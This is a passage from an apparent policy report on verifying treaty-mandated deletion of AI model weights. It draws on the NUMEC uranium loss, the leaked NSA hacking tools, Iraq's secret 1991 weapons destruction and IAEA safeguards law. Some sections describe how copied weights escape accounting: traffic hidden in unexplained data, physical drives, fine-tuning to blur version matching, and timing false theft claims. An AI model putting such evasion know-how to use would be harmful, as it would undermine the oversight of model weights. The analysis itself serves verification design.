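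Every term in the balance is a measurement. Suppose a plant opens the year with 100 kilograms, receives 900, ships 880 and closes with 110. Ten kilograms are unaccounted for. Suppose also that the typical error is 0.5 percent for receipts and shipments, and 2 percent for stock, which includes scrap that is hard to sample. The four errors are then 2.0, 4.5, 4.4 and 2.2 kilograms. If they are independent, the typical error of the whole balance is

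√(2.0² + 4.5² + 4.4² + 2.2²) ≈ 7 kilograms.

If the errors follow a bell curve, a plant that lost nothing would still show a shortage of 10 kilograms or more about one year in 13, and a plant that had 10 kilograms stolen would show no shortage just as often.

Better instruments would reduce the measurement error but would not show why the uranium was missing. Even if the plant knew that exactly 10 kilograms were missing, the balance would be the same whether the uranium was dust in the ventilation ducts, an employee had stolen it, or the owner had secretly sold it to a foreign government. To find the cause, investigators would need other evidence, such as witnesses, security records or the uranium itself.

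Some errors also add up over the years instead of cancelling out. For example, waste may contain slightly more uranium than recorded, and material sticks to pipes and equipment. *Highly Enriched Uranium* lists a shortage of 1,017 kilograms at the government's Y-12 plant in Tennessee and an apparent gain of 422 kilograms at its Savannah River site in South Carolina. Theft presumably doesn't explain the gain, so bookkeeping and measurement at a large site could be wrong by hundreds of kilograms.

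### Lost in the plant or sent to Israel

NUMEC described its work on the rocket contract as extremely dirty and dusty, and a Westinghouse official confirmed that nobody had enough experience with the process to judge its losses. The AEC's surveyors thought the plant's overall loss was larger than at comparable companies, but not unexpectedly so. Charles Keller, who led the AEC's outside checks on the plant's uranium accounts, told the FBI in 1979 that sloppy operations had probably caused most of the loss. He thought removing even 50 kilograms would have taken a great deal of collusion, but NRC staff later concluded that it would have been fairly easy.

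The 95 kilograms workers recovered from the buildings also support Keller's view, because they show that the plant could hold a lot of uranium without anyone knowing. Another company, Nuclear Fuels Services, ended up 325 kilograms short, nearly as much as NUMEC.

Two former NRC officials, Gilinsky and Mattson (2014), make the fullest case for diversion in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* They say NUMEC lost a significantly larger share of the uranium it processed than other firms did. They also argue that Israel wanted highly enriched uranium before it could make enough plutonium, and that NUMEC regularly sent it sizeable nuclear shipments that the AEC didn't check. Shapiro knew senior Israeli intelligence and nuclear officials. Four Israelis with intelligence connections visited the plant in September 1968, officially to discuss plutonium-powered generators.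 Because the visit came three years after the inventory, it is better evidence of the company's connections than of what happened to the uranium missing in 1965.

A former employee also told the FBI in 1980 that he had seen men loading canisters of the kind used for highly enriched uranium onto a truck one night in spring 1965, while Shapiro paced the loading dock. He said the shipping order listed Israel as the destination and that a manager threatened to fire him if he talked. His account is specific, but he gave it 15 years later, after the plant's next owner had dismissed him.

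The most important evidence is still largely secret. The CIA reportedly found uranium enriched to 97.7 percent in environmental samples taken near Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex. According to Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair*, a commentary on 42 declassified documents, such uranium came only from a government plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, which made it for naval reactors, and NUMEC processed it into fuel. Glenn Seaborg, a former AEC chairman, recorded in 1978 that two government investigators had told him of Portsmouth uranium picked up in Israel. He added that it might have come from official sales, but Mattson answers that the fuel the United States sold to Israel was only 93 percent enriched.

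That answer is convincing if the samples were 97.7 percent enriched. But Seaborg's note doesn't give the enrichment, and the CIA has released neither the analysis nor the name of the laboratory. The rocket contract also used uranium enriched to about 93 percent, so a 97.7 percent sample would have to come from the plant's naval work. At best, the sample could show where the material came from but not who let it out, and the same is true of a test that matches a surfaced model to its developer.

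Shapiro denied that any uranium had been diverted. The Justice Department never charged him, and he died in 2016. Mattson, who believes that Israel got the uranium, calls the evidence strong but not incontrovertible.

### Why nobody settled the matter

Investigators couldn't tell when or where in the plant the uranium had disappeared. The General Accounting Office couldn't trace the rocket contract's material from one process to the next because staff had lost or discarded some of the transfer slips. Supervisors had also destroyed many production records during a clean-up in early 1964, while employees were on strike. The AEC called the destruction inadvertent. Keller thought such sloppy record-keeping would have been ideal for a thief.

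The search for a thief also started late. In February 1966 the AEC decided against asking the FBI to investigate the loss, because it had no evidence of a crime. When FBI agents interviewed Shapiro that June about his Israeli business, they didn't ask about the missing uranium. A second FBI inquiry, requested by the CIA in 1968, concentrated on his Israeli contacts and ended the next year. No attorney general ordered the bureau to investigate the disappearance itself until 1976. Gilinsky and Mattson say the AEC had discouraged an earlier investigation because publicity would have exposed its weak controls and hurt its plans for nuclear power. Whatever its reason, the AEC was deciding whether to call in the FBI after its own rules had failed.

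By then secrecy was also an obstacle, because the CIA withheld some of what it knew from the FBI to protect its sources. In July 1977 a National Security Council staff member called the CIA's case "persuasive, though not conclusive". Five days later the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told President Carter that every piece of evidence was matched by another pointing the other way, so one had to judge by instinct. In the same memorandum he discussed how to keep public attention away from the CIA's information during a diplomatic trip to the Middle East. Congress's auditors reported in 1978 that every investigation had ended with "no definitive answer", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*.

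In February 1966, AEC staff advised the commissioners to tell Congress that they had no evidence or suspicion of diversion, but couldn't say unequivocally that none had happened.

### What the IAEA can do without proof

The International Atomic Energy Agency has a rule for that situation in its standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, which dates from 1972. The agreement applies to states that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would not have covered Apollo, because the United States is a nuclear-weapon state.

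Under paragraph 68, a state must send the agency a special report without delay if an unusual incident leads it to believe that it has lost, or may have lost, more than an agreed amount of nuclear material. It must also report if the containment has unexpectedly changed so that someone could have removed material without permission. The state therefore can't wait to report until it knows what happened.

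Under paragraph 19, if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material to nuclear weapons, its Board of Governors may report the state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. According to Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, the negotiators chose this wording because they doubted that inspectors could ever prove diversion in practice. An explanatory text by the IAEA adds that the Board may also report a state when the obstacle to verification is only technical.

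The state has some protection, because the Board must consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. Under paragraph 18, the Board can also demand urgent steps that would make verification possible. If the state refuses to cooperate, Carlson argues, the refusal is enough for a finding of non-compliance, and the Board need not decide whether any diversion took place.

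It is less clear how much suspicion the Board needs to find non-compliance. Carlson says the Board can't simply treat an unknown purpose as diversion and must find diversion more likely than not. But he also concludes that it may find non-compliance whenever the agency can't verify compliance, which is a lower standard. He notes that the agency has no accepted definition of either "diversion" or "non-compliance".

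The Board has sometimes accepted that a state was careless. In 2004 and 2005 it took up cases in which South Korea and Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. It considered the breaches very serious but did not find non-compliance. Carlson attributes the failures to problems such as poor training and weak regulators. He thinks such a failure to declare shifts the burden to the state, which must show that it wasn't hiding a diversion. The amount and type of material matter, as does any sign of weapons research.

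The Board went further with North Korea, deciding at its meeting of 31 March and 1 April 1993 to report the country to the United Nations. North Korea had refused a special inspection of two sites after inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. The title of the IAEA's *Report By the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) cites both North Korea's non-compliance and the agency's "inability to verify the non-diversion" of material. The agency thus acted without having to prove that North Korea had used plutonium for a weapon. The report didn't bring North Korea back into compliance, and the country tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

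A similar rule would change the outcome for Party A, which in the earlier example had a 31 percent chance of having kept a copy. A treaty body that could act only if a violation was more likely than not would have to drop the case. Under a version of paragraph 19, the body could demand access and explanations, and act if A refused.

### Copied weights leave no shortage

The balance doesn't work for AI models, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A thief who takes 10 kilograms of uranium leaves the plant with 10 kilograms less, even if measurement error hides the difference. Suppose a developer started with 5,000 recorded copies of a model's weights, made no more, sent none out and has 5,000 at the end. Even with a perfectly accurate count, the balance is zero whether or not a thief made another copy and took it away.

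The balance would also miss a copy that the developer had secretly kept off the list. At Apollo, each kilogram that workers later recovered from the building was one that no thief could have taken, but finding a hidden copy of a model doesn't reduce the number of others that may exist.

A developer could instead try to account for all the data leaving its building, but measurement error would be a problem, as it was at the uranium plant. If a data centre sent out 1,000 terabytes a day and its operator could explain 99.9 percent of the traffic, the remaining terabyte would be enough to hold a one-terabyte model. A thief could also spread the copying over weeks, or carry the file out on a drive, in which case the traffic would not include it.

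The duty to report is easier to apply to weights, and a deletion treaty could include one. The second part of paragraph 68 suits weights especially well because it applies when removal has become possible, even if nothing is missing. A developer that found an intruder on the servers holding its model would have to report the intrusion, even if every file were still in place.

Paragraph 19's standard of proof can also apply to a deletion treaty, but it would need a limit. Inspectors can usually verify that a cooperative state's uranium is where it should be. If Barnett is right, nobody can yet verify that a party has kept no copy of a model, so paragraph 19 as worded would allow action against every party that had ever owned a model, including those that deleted everything. The treaty body would have to rely on the paragraph's other requirements and judge each party by the safeguards it had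 accepted and how fully it answered questions.

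## The stolen NSA hacking tools that surfaced in 2016 and 2017

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing what were apparently hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA still had its own copies, and at least two other groups turned out to have versions of some tools. Nobody has publicly established how the files got out, but researchers at two security companies compared dates and code and showed that foreign hackers had some of the tools before the public saw them.

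### From an auction to WannaCry

In their first post, the Shadow Brokers offered to auction "cyber weapons" from the Equation Group, researchers' name for a hacking team that most of them believe belongs to the NSA. The Shadow Brokers gave away some tools as samples and posted an encrypted file for the winning bidder. They asked for at least one million bitcoin, according to *Ghost hackers* (2026), a TechCrunch retrospective. The samples targeted firewalls and other network equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. Their names matched those of NSA programmes that the former contractor Edward Snowden had revealed, and the newest files appeared to date from 2013, according to Fortune (2016).

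The auction was probably a ruse, because the group later published many of the tools for free. Its largest release came on 14 April 2017 and included EternalBlue, which helps an attacker spread from one Windows computer to others on the same network. North Korean hackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a worm that locked files and demanded a ransom in May 2017. Russian hackers then built it into NotPetya, which spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets and caused about $10 billion in damage.

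Microsoft had patched the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before the release, so the tool worked only on computers without the patch. A stolen AI model is different because no such patch could make it useless.

### How the files left the NSA

Investigators first suspected that an NSA operative had exposed the tools by mistake. *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (Reuters, September 2016) cites people with direct knowledge of the FBI-led inquiry. Its main theory was that the operative had left the tools on a remote computer about three years earlier and Russian hackers had found them. The operative had admitted the error soon after making it. Investigators discounted a break-in at NSA headquarters and a leaker like Snowden, but they hadn't ruled out that the operative had exposed the tools on purpose.

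The theory fits the 2013 dates on the first files. It doesn't necessarily explain the Windows tools, which the Shadow Brokers hadn't yet published.

By November 2017 officials still didn't know whether hackers had broken in, an insider had leaked the files, or both, according to *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Authorities had arrested three employees since 2015 for taking classified files. One potential suspect was Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken secret material from the agency, but prosecutors never charged him over the leak. The Shadow Brokers stayed active online while he was in custody, so somebody else was posting, though the files could still have come from him.

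As of May 2026 no one had been charged over the leak. Officials told Reuters that publishing the tools instead of selling them pointed to a government, and *Ghost hackers* calls a Russian spy operation the most widely credited theory. But the security technologist Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, pointed out that publication made little sense for Russia, which could have used the tools to attack other countries or to detect American hacking at home. The tools were much more useful for both purposes while they stayed secret.

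The NSA had its own records, the FBI's help and a strong motive to find out how its files got out. If it still couldn't explain the leak, a developer that really was robbed may not be able to explain its own loss either, so a treaty body shouldn't treat a vague account of a theft as a sign of guilt. A victim that doesn't know how the theft happened also can't be sure that it is over. In a Euronews (2017) report, the analyst Michael Leiter warned that more NSA information could leak while the root cause remained unknown.

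The agency did know about one exposure for about three years and didn't warn the equipment makers. Reuters reported that the agency tuned its sensors to detect anyone else using the tools, and that it felt no obligation to warn the companies at once because it saw no spies or criminals using the tools on American or allied targets. The lack of detections was weak reassurance, because a thief can hold a file without using it, or use it where nobody is looking. Two Chinese groups were using versions of other NSA tools during that period.

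### A version that was newer than the leaked one

*Buckeye*, a 2019 study by the American security company Symantec, covers DoublePulsar, a tool that gives an attacker hidden access to a computer. The Shadow Brokers released the tool in April 2017, but Symantec found that Buckeye, a hacking group that other researchers link to China, had used a variant on 31 March 2016 against a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, against an educational institution in Belgium. In Hong Kong the attackers delivered it with malware that Symantec already knew to be Buckeye's. The date comes from an attack rather than from a timestamp that a programmer could have altered.

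Symantec then compared the two versions. Buckeye's appeared to contain code for newer editions of Windows, including Windows 8.1, which Microsoft released in October 2013. It also had an extra layer of disguise, which Symantec thought the tool's original developers might have written. If they did, Buckeye's variant came from a later NSA version than the one the Shadow Brokers published, and the two groups probably got their copies separately.

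Symantec couldn't establish how Buckeye obtained the tool. It thought Buckeye had most likely rebuilt it from recorded network traffic, perhaps after watching an NSA attack. It considered a badly secured NSA server or a rogue insider less likely, but didn't rule out either. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team that serves the EU's institutions, relayed Symantec's finding and also noted that how Buckeye got the tool was unknown.

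Symantec also couldn't say who had the variant later. Buckeye seemed to shut down in mid-2017, but somebody kept using its variant until at least September 2018. Buckeye may have continued in secret or passed the tool to another group. Recognising a file's version therefore doesn't show who has it now.

The traffic explanation has no close parallel for stolen weights. To use DoublePulsar, an attacker must send its code to the target, where a skilled defender might capture it. A developer can use a model to answer millions of questions without sending anyone the weights, so someone who records the answers can only use them to train an imitation.

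### How Check Point told the copy from the original

The second study offers stronger evidence of copying. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), by two researchers at the security company Check Point, examined a tool that Microsoft had attributed to APT31, another Chinese group. The American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin had caught the tool and reported it. Itkin and Cohen named it Jian and found that it closely resembled EpMe, an NSA tool that had existed since at least 2013 and was part of the Shadow Brokers' April 2017 release.

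Two teams can discover the same flaw in Windows independently, so a shared target did not prove copying. The researchers looked for matching details that had no effect on whether the tool worked. Both programs named a window "h", numbered a print job 5 and used the same two-character string, which meant nothing in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Two teams would be very unlikely to pick all of these details by chance.

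To find out who had copied whom, Itkin and Cohen looked for mistakes and leftovers:

- Jian contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The NSA had a reason to write that code, because EpMe shared a component with another tool that did work on Windows 2000. APT31 had no known reason.
- Jian's programmers had renumbered some values but left other parts of the program using the old numbers, as if they were afraid of breaking code they didn't fully understand.
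- NSA tools had used the window name "h" since at least 2008.

They concluded that APT31 had copied the NSA's tool, and that it had worked from the actual program files and not from recorded traffic.

Jian's core carried a build date of 27 October 2014, and the finished tool one of 6 May 2015. Programmers can fake build dates, but Microsoft publicly described Jian in March 2017, more than two weeks before the Shadow Brokers released EpMe. So APT31 can't have copied EpMe from the public release, even if both build dates are false. If they are, though, APT31 might have got the files privately from the Shadow Brokers, who had been offering tools for sale since August 2016. Only the build dates put the copying as early as 2014.

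Itkin and Cohen suggest that APT31 may have captured the files during an NSA attack on a Chinese target, captured them during an NSA attack on a third party's network that APT31 was also watching, or broken into the NSA's own infrastructure. The files can't show which of these happened.

Researchers could compare Jian with the NSA original only because the Shadow Brokers had published the original. Before that, outsiders had no reason to connect Jian with the NSA, and Microsoft named the Chinese group that used it. Investigators of a surfaced model would likewise have nothing to compare it with if its developer had deleted the original and nobody else had kept measurements of it.

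### What dates and versions can prove

A copy must have left its owner between the date its version was created and the date somebody first saw it elsewhere.

| Copy | Earliest date it could have left | Latest date it could have left |
|---|---|---|
| The Shadow Brokers' first samples | 2013, the date of the newest files | August 2016, the first post |
| Buckeye's DoublePulsar | Around late 2013, if the NSA wrote the code for Windows 8.1 | 31 March 2016, the first known attack |
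| APT31's copy of EpMe | About 2013, the date of the known NSA version | October 2014, the build date of Jian's core |

These periods overlap, so they don't show who took the NSA's files first. In *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014*, Schneier (2021) wrote that Chinese hackers probably stole the tool years before Russian hackers stole and published it. The evidence supports this order for when the two groups' copies became visible, but not for the thefts. If the Shadow Brokers found EpMe in 2013 along with the firewall tools, they had it before APT31 built Jian.

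The periods also don't show how the files got out, since a careless operative, a bribed employee or a foreign hacker could each have let out the same file with the same date. Even the earliest date needs careful reading, because someone could have taken a 2013 file from an old archive in 2015.

Schneier's larger point is sound, however. More than one party apparently obtained the same tool, and only one published it. When a model surfaces, investigators likewise can't assume it is the only missing copy.

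### Dating a surfaced model

The same reasoning could test a theft claim, although nobody has yet used it in a dispute over a deleted model. Developers save many checkpoints during training and often release several versions afterwards. If investigators had dated measurements of each one, they could look for the version that a surfaced copy matches. (A watermark like the one in Miqu might show whose copy leaked, while the version limits when it leaked.)

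Suppose Party A says that hackers took its model on 1 October and declares deletion in January. It had finished one version in August and an improved one in November.

If the surfaced copy is the August version, it is consistent with A's claim but doesn't prove it, because A could have kept an August file itself. If the copy is the November version, the claim is wrong as stated, because that file didn't exist at the time of the claimed October theft. A might have mistaken the date, or the hackers might have come back, but A would have to change its account and support the new one. A dishonest party could choose a theft date that fits the surfaced version if it learned which version that was before making its claim.

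The version of a discovered copy is useful evidence even when it contradicts nothing. In the earlier example, finding a copy raised the probability that A had kept one to 31 percent. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 percent of stolen copies are outdated, because thieves take what they can reach, but only 10 percent of retained copies are, because a party that risks a penalty would want its best model. Assume also that if A kept a copy and lost another to thieves, investigators are equally likely to be examining either. Finding an outdated version then lowers the probability that A kept a copy from 31 to 14 percent, and finding the final version raises it to 48 percent.

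A party that expected this test could keep an older checkpoint. It would then have a weaker model, which makes cheating somewhat less attractive, but the evidence would point towards a thief.

### If someone trains the copy further

Anyone who holds a copy can train it further. This changes the weights, so the surfaced file no longer exactly matches any version the developer recorded. Investigators could still look for the closest recorded version, but they might pick the wrong one.

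In a simplified calculation, the distance between two versions is how much their weights differ overall, and A's August and November versions are one unit apart. A thief takes the August version and trains it until it is five units away. If this training moves the weights in a direction unrelated to A's own later work, the thief's model ends up about 5.1 units (√(5² + 1²)) from the November version, so investigators would correctly pick August, but by a small margin.

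But the thief may train on data similar to A's, which would push the weights partly in the same direction. If slightly more than half a unit of the movement is toward the November version, the thief's model ends up closer to November than to August. Investigators would then date the copy too late, and A's true account of an October theft would look false. Real models have billions of weights and may not behave this neatly, so a treaty body would need to experiment on actual checkpoints before relying on the nearest match.

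Further training also gives a dishonest party an excuse. Suppose the surfaced model can describe events from February, a month after A's declaration, without looking them up. Somebody must have trained it after those events, but A can say that the thief did, and the new knowledge alone can't show otherwise. Symantec had a similar problem with DoublePulsar's extra disguise, and could say only that the original authors might have created it. Program code can preserve its authors' habits and mistakes, as Jian did, but changed weights probably reveal much less about who changed them.

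If the surfaced file matches the November version exactly or differs only by rounding, A can't plausibly claim that a thief made it by training the August version, because separate training wouldn't produce the same billions of numbers. This evidence weakens the more someone trains the copy, and eventually investigators may be able to show only that it descends from one of A's models. That much training would be hard for a holder with only a few hidden chips.

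## Iraq's unwitnessed destruction of weapons in 1991

A treaty body can also refuse to believe an account that is mostly true. In 1992 Iraq told UN inspectors that it had secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons the summer before. It had done so, but no inspector had watched, and Iraq was still trying to prove it when the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

### What Iraq hid and then destroyed

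After a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq had 15 days to list what it had and where. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the list and supervise the destruction. Other states would keep refusing to buy Iraqi goods until the Council agreed that Iraq had finished.

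Iraq's list left out much of its arsenal. According to an UNSCOM briefing published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq declared 48 working missiles and hid 85. It declared 30 "special" warheads, built to carry chemical or biological agents, and hid another 45, and it declared no biological weapons.

Iraqi officials later said they had kept these weapons for about two months because they thought the country's existence was in danger. In early July 1991 Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons industry, ordered their destruction. Crews blew up missiles and warheads, buried the pieces in the desert and melted down other equipment. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a list of open questions from the body that replaced UNSCOM, records Iraq's explanation that the weapons would otherwise "complicate matters and prolong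 the process". Destroying them in secret also let Iraq avoid admitting that its declaration had been false.

Destroying the weapons in secret was itself a violation, since the resolution required international supervision. Iraq told UNSCOM about the destroyed missiles and chemical weapons in March 1992 but kept hiding its biological programme. In July 1995, facing overwhelming evidence, it admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them in weapons. Hussein Kamal defected to Jordan the next month. Iraq then blamed him for the concealment, handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm and admitted that it had filled bombs and warheads with the agents.

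### How the inspectors tested the account

In 1997 Iraq wrote to the Security Council that it had kept no written or visual records, because it hadn't foreseen having to "prove the destruction to anybody". The inspectors therefore had to work out what had happened from whatever was left.

The special warheads were much easier to account for when inspectors witnessed their destruction. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 29 of the 30 declared warheads and took the last one away for analysis. Accounting for the 45 that Iraq had hidden took until 1998. Inspectors dug up remnants and matched them to between 43 and 45 warheads, while Iraq changed its account many times. Iraq also admitted planting extra nose cones at a destruction site to make the numbers match, even though its claim to have destroyed the warheads was largely true.

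Aerial photographs showed that Iraq had given false dates for some of the destruction. Iraq said that 15 warheads had arrived at a site called Nibai at 10 p.m. on 8 July 1991 and that its crews had destroyed them there the next day. It produced a document to support this, but a photograph from 9 July showed no warheads and no sign of destruction. Iraq also said it had destroyed some missile launchers at Bismayah in July, then changed the date to October when photographs contradicted it. According to the UNSCOM briefing, Iraq had coached its witnesses to support the July date for six years.

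Iraq maintained that it had never filled the destroyed special warheads with chemical agents. But UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999) reports that laboratories found breakdown products of nerve agents, in particular VX, on some of the remnants.

Iraq often said that the documents inspectors wanted no longer existed, but inspectors often found them or Iraq later produced them. One document that turned up in July 1998 suggested that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it claimed. If so, Iraq had more bombs at the start of 1991 than UNSCOM had assumed, and its whole account of what it had destroyed was in doubt. Iraq later said that the document omitted three airbases whose records were lost.

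Interviews helped less than the inspectors had hoped. Between January and March 2003, UNMOVIC asked for 54 private interviews with Iraqi scientists and got 14, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Iraq also supplied the names of many people who had taken part in the destruction, but this gave UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, a new reason for suspicion. In a speech published by the Acronym Institute, he said that if Iraq knew in such detail who had taken part, it surely had records of what they had destroyed.

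Liquids were harder to trace than bombs because they leave no fragments to count when poured out. In March 2003, Iraq was still preparing a method for showing how much VX and anthrax it had destroyed, according to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003). UNMOVIC (2005) concluded that the secret destruction had eliminated essential physical evidence and left serious uncertainty about how much VX Iraq had made.

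Some of Iraq's explanations resembled a theft claim. It said that soon after the war it had "lost" 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and that the agent would have decayed long ago. But when inspectors tested a dozen mustard shells from a former storage site in 1998, the agent was still 94 to 97 percent pure. In 2003 Iraq suggested that the figure of 550 might be an error caused by approximate counts. It also claimed that somebody had stolen a 50-tonne trailer imported for building a missile launcher. UNMOVIC had no confirmation of the theft and cited the missing trailer among its reasons to suspect that Iraq was trying to rebuild its missile force.

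### Counting the R-400 bombs

Iraq said it had filled 157 R-400 aerial bombs with biological agents and destroyed them in 1991 at a firing range called Al Azzizziyah. UNSCOM dug there in 1997 but stopped because of the risk from unexploded bombs. Iraq resumed the digging in February 2003, with UNMOVIC watching.

| | Bombs |
|---|---|
| Iraq's declared total | 157 |
| Accounted for by UNSCOM's excavation | 24 |
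| Accounted for by the 2003 excavation | 104 |
| Unresolved when inspectors left | 29 |

The excavations accounted for 128 of the 157 bombs, or 82 percent. Liquid from two of the bombs tested positive for anthrax, which fits Iraq's account. The other 29 might have been in ground nobody had dug up or in pieces too small to identify, or Iraq might never have destroyed them.

Finding all 157 bombs would not have proved that Iraq had destroyed all its biological R-400s. The total was Iraq's own figure, and Iraq had already raised its count of R-400s of every kind from 1,200 to 1,550. The base plates that inspectors used to count destroyed bombs looked the same on chemical and biological bombs, so some of the 128 may have been chemical. A photograph from October 1991 showed biological R-400s at an airbase two months after Iraq said it had destroyed the last of them. In early March 2003, UNMOVIC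 thought the digging was unlikely to settle the matter, and it could not rule out that some filled bombs remained.

UNSCOM had also tried counting parachute tail sections, which every R-400 needed and which Iraq took from its imported bombs. If inspectors could establish what had happened to all the tail sections, they would know the maximum number of R-400s Iraq could have built, whatever it declared.

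### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country without having to rely on Saddam's government. In its 2004 report, the group judged that Iraq had destroyed almost all its prohibited weapons in 1991, most of them in July. It found no evidence that contradicted this.

The Iraq Survey Group noted that some weapons had escaped destruction or were only partly damaged, and it expected that more might turn up. According to an annex by the group, it recovered 53 old chemical munitions from May 2004 onwards. One was an artillery shell containing the nerve agent sarin, which insurgents had tried to use as an improvised bomb. The group also concluded that Saddam had wanted to restore his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

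The report supports Iraq's main claim but not its account of events, which included false dates and planted evidence. Iraq was therefore dishonest, unlike a compliant party that suffers a theft, but it had almost none of the weapons that inspectors were still looking for in 2003.

### Why a true account was hard to believe

According to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, UNSCOM reported in June 1995 that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's missile and chemical programmes, and that the remaining uncertainties didn't suggest an effort to hide weapons. Two months later, Hussein Kamal's defection led to the release of documents showing that Iraq had substantially misled the inspectors. UNSCOM withdrew its favourable conclusions, which it said had generally rested on taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

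From then on the inspectors acted more like detectives than auditors. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* says that Iraq's early lies made it almost impossible to dispel the suspicion that it was hiding more. Each admission had turned out to be partial, so a complete one would have looked like another partial one.

American intelligence analysts made a similar mistake. The CIA examined it in *Misreading Intentions*, a secret January 2006 review that the National Security Archive later published. According to excerpts in Time, Iraq gave up widespread deception and chose to disclose more, but analysts had grown used to a pattern of "cheat and retreat" and found it hard to accept new Iraqi statements. Their suspicion was reasonable given Iraq's record, but it was hard to correct because they could read more cooperation as another retreat.

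Iraq complained that inspectors would always want more, whatever it did, and that the process was a pretext for endless sanctions. In August 1998 it insisted that UNSCOM either show that it still had banned weapons or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled most of the information. The objection was sensible, but it left Iraq having to prove that nothing remained. UNMOVIC later called proving the negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". Many Security Council members had expected the inspectors' work to take perhaps a year, but after twelve years it was unfinished and sanctions were still in force.

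The unresolved items were part of the argument for the 2003 invasion, but they don't fully explain the decision to invade. Security Council members all had the same inspectors' reports but were deeply divided over the war, as the Acronym Institute describes. The decision also depended on how much risk each government would accept and what else it wanted in Iraq.

### Why inspectors should watch a deletion

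Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, said it was wrong to assume that something existed just because it was unaccounted for. He also said Iraq should have produced either the missing items or convincing evidence that they were gone. A deletion treaty would face the same difficulty if a party listed 5,000 copies of a model and could show what had happened to only 4,900.

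The more often honest parties leave a gap, the less suspicious the gap is. Suppose, using invented figures, that inspectors think there is a 50 percent chance that a party kept one of its listed copies, and that any party that kept one would leave a gap. If parties delete their models privately and keep poor records, perhaps 90 percent of the honest ones would leave a gap too. Finding a gap would then raise the probability of cheating only from 50 to 53 percent (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.45)). If a treaty body punished every gap, nearly half of the parties it punished would be honest.

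If inspectors watch the deletion and keep the records, honest parties might leave a gap in only 5 percent of cases. The same gap would then raise the probability that a party kept weights to 95 percent. Witnesses thus protect honest parties and make the remaining discrepancies worth investigating.

Inspectors would need to be present before anyone erased any weights. They could list each known copy, check that it was the right model, watch staff wipe or shred the drive, and keep their own record. The treaty should also forbid parties from destroying access logs and training records along with the weights, since Iraq's missing records caused nearly as much trouble as its missing weapons. It could also give a party that had submitted a false list some time to correct it and delete the remaining copies under supervision. Iraq had no such offer, and destroying the weapons in secret looked like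 the easier option.

Inspectors don't always need to have witnessed the destruction. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs before it told the world about them, but it then invited inspectors in, and they accepted its declaration. UNMOVIC contrasts the openness of South Africa and Libya with Iraq's conduct. But a treaty can't count on its parties being that open, and a party that wanted to cheat could imitate openness.

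The calculation covers only listed copies, and a cheating party could leave one off the list, as Syria did with its hidden bombs and Iraq did with its warheads. UNSCOM dealt properly with all 30 warheads that Iraq declared, but learned nothing from them about the 45 that Iraq had left out.

Inspectors can count parts to estimate how many weapons a state might have left undeclared. Each R-400 needed a tail section and each special warhead needed structural rings, and Iraq had bought many of these parts abroad. Copying a model uses up no scarce parts, so inspectors can't use this method to estimate the maximum number of copies. Witnesses can confirm that staff destroyed the file on a particular drive, but on Barnett's argument they can't establish that no other copy exists.

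## Treaty rules for judging a claim of theft

Because inspectors can't rule out a hidden copy, a treaty body would have to judge theft claims on incomplete evidence. International law has no special rule for stolen AI models, but its general rules cover states that deny knowledge, blame events beyond their control, or want to suspend a treaty that another party has broken.

### The mines in the Corfu Channel

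On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu, and more than 40 sailors died. The British navy had swept the channel in 1944 and checked it again in early 1945, so somebody had laid the mines since then. Three weeks after the explosions, British minesweepers found 22 more. Albania denied laying them or knowing about them.

Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice (1949) and offered three versions of events. First, it suggested that Albania had laid the mines, but it gave no evidence, and Albania had only a few launches and motor boats. Second, it argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's help or consent. A naval officer testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav ships shortly before the explosions. The Court found that his testimony didn't show where the ships had laid them, and that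 such a serious charge needed more certainty. Third, Britain argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them.

The last argument succeeded, although the Court refused to shift the burden of proof. A state may not know about everything unlawful that happens on its territory, so Britain still had to prove that Albania knew. But a state can't answer a request for an explanation merely by pleading ignorance, and it may have to say what it has done to find out. Because the state in control of the territory usually controls the evidence too, the Court allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

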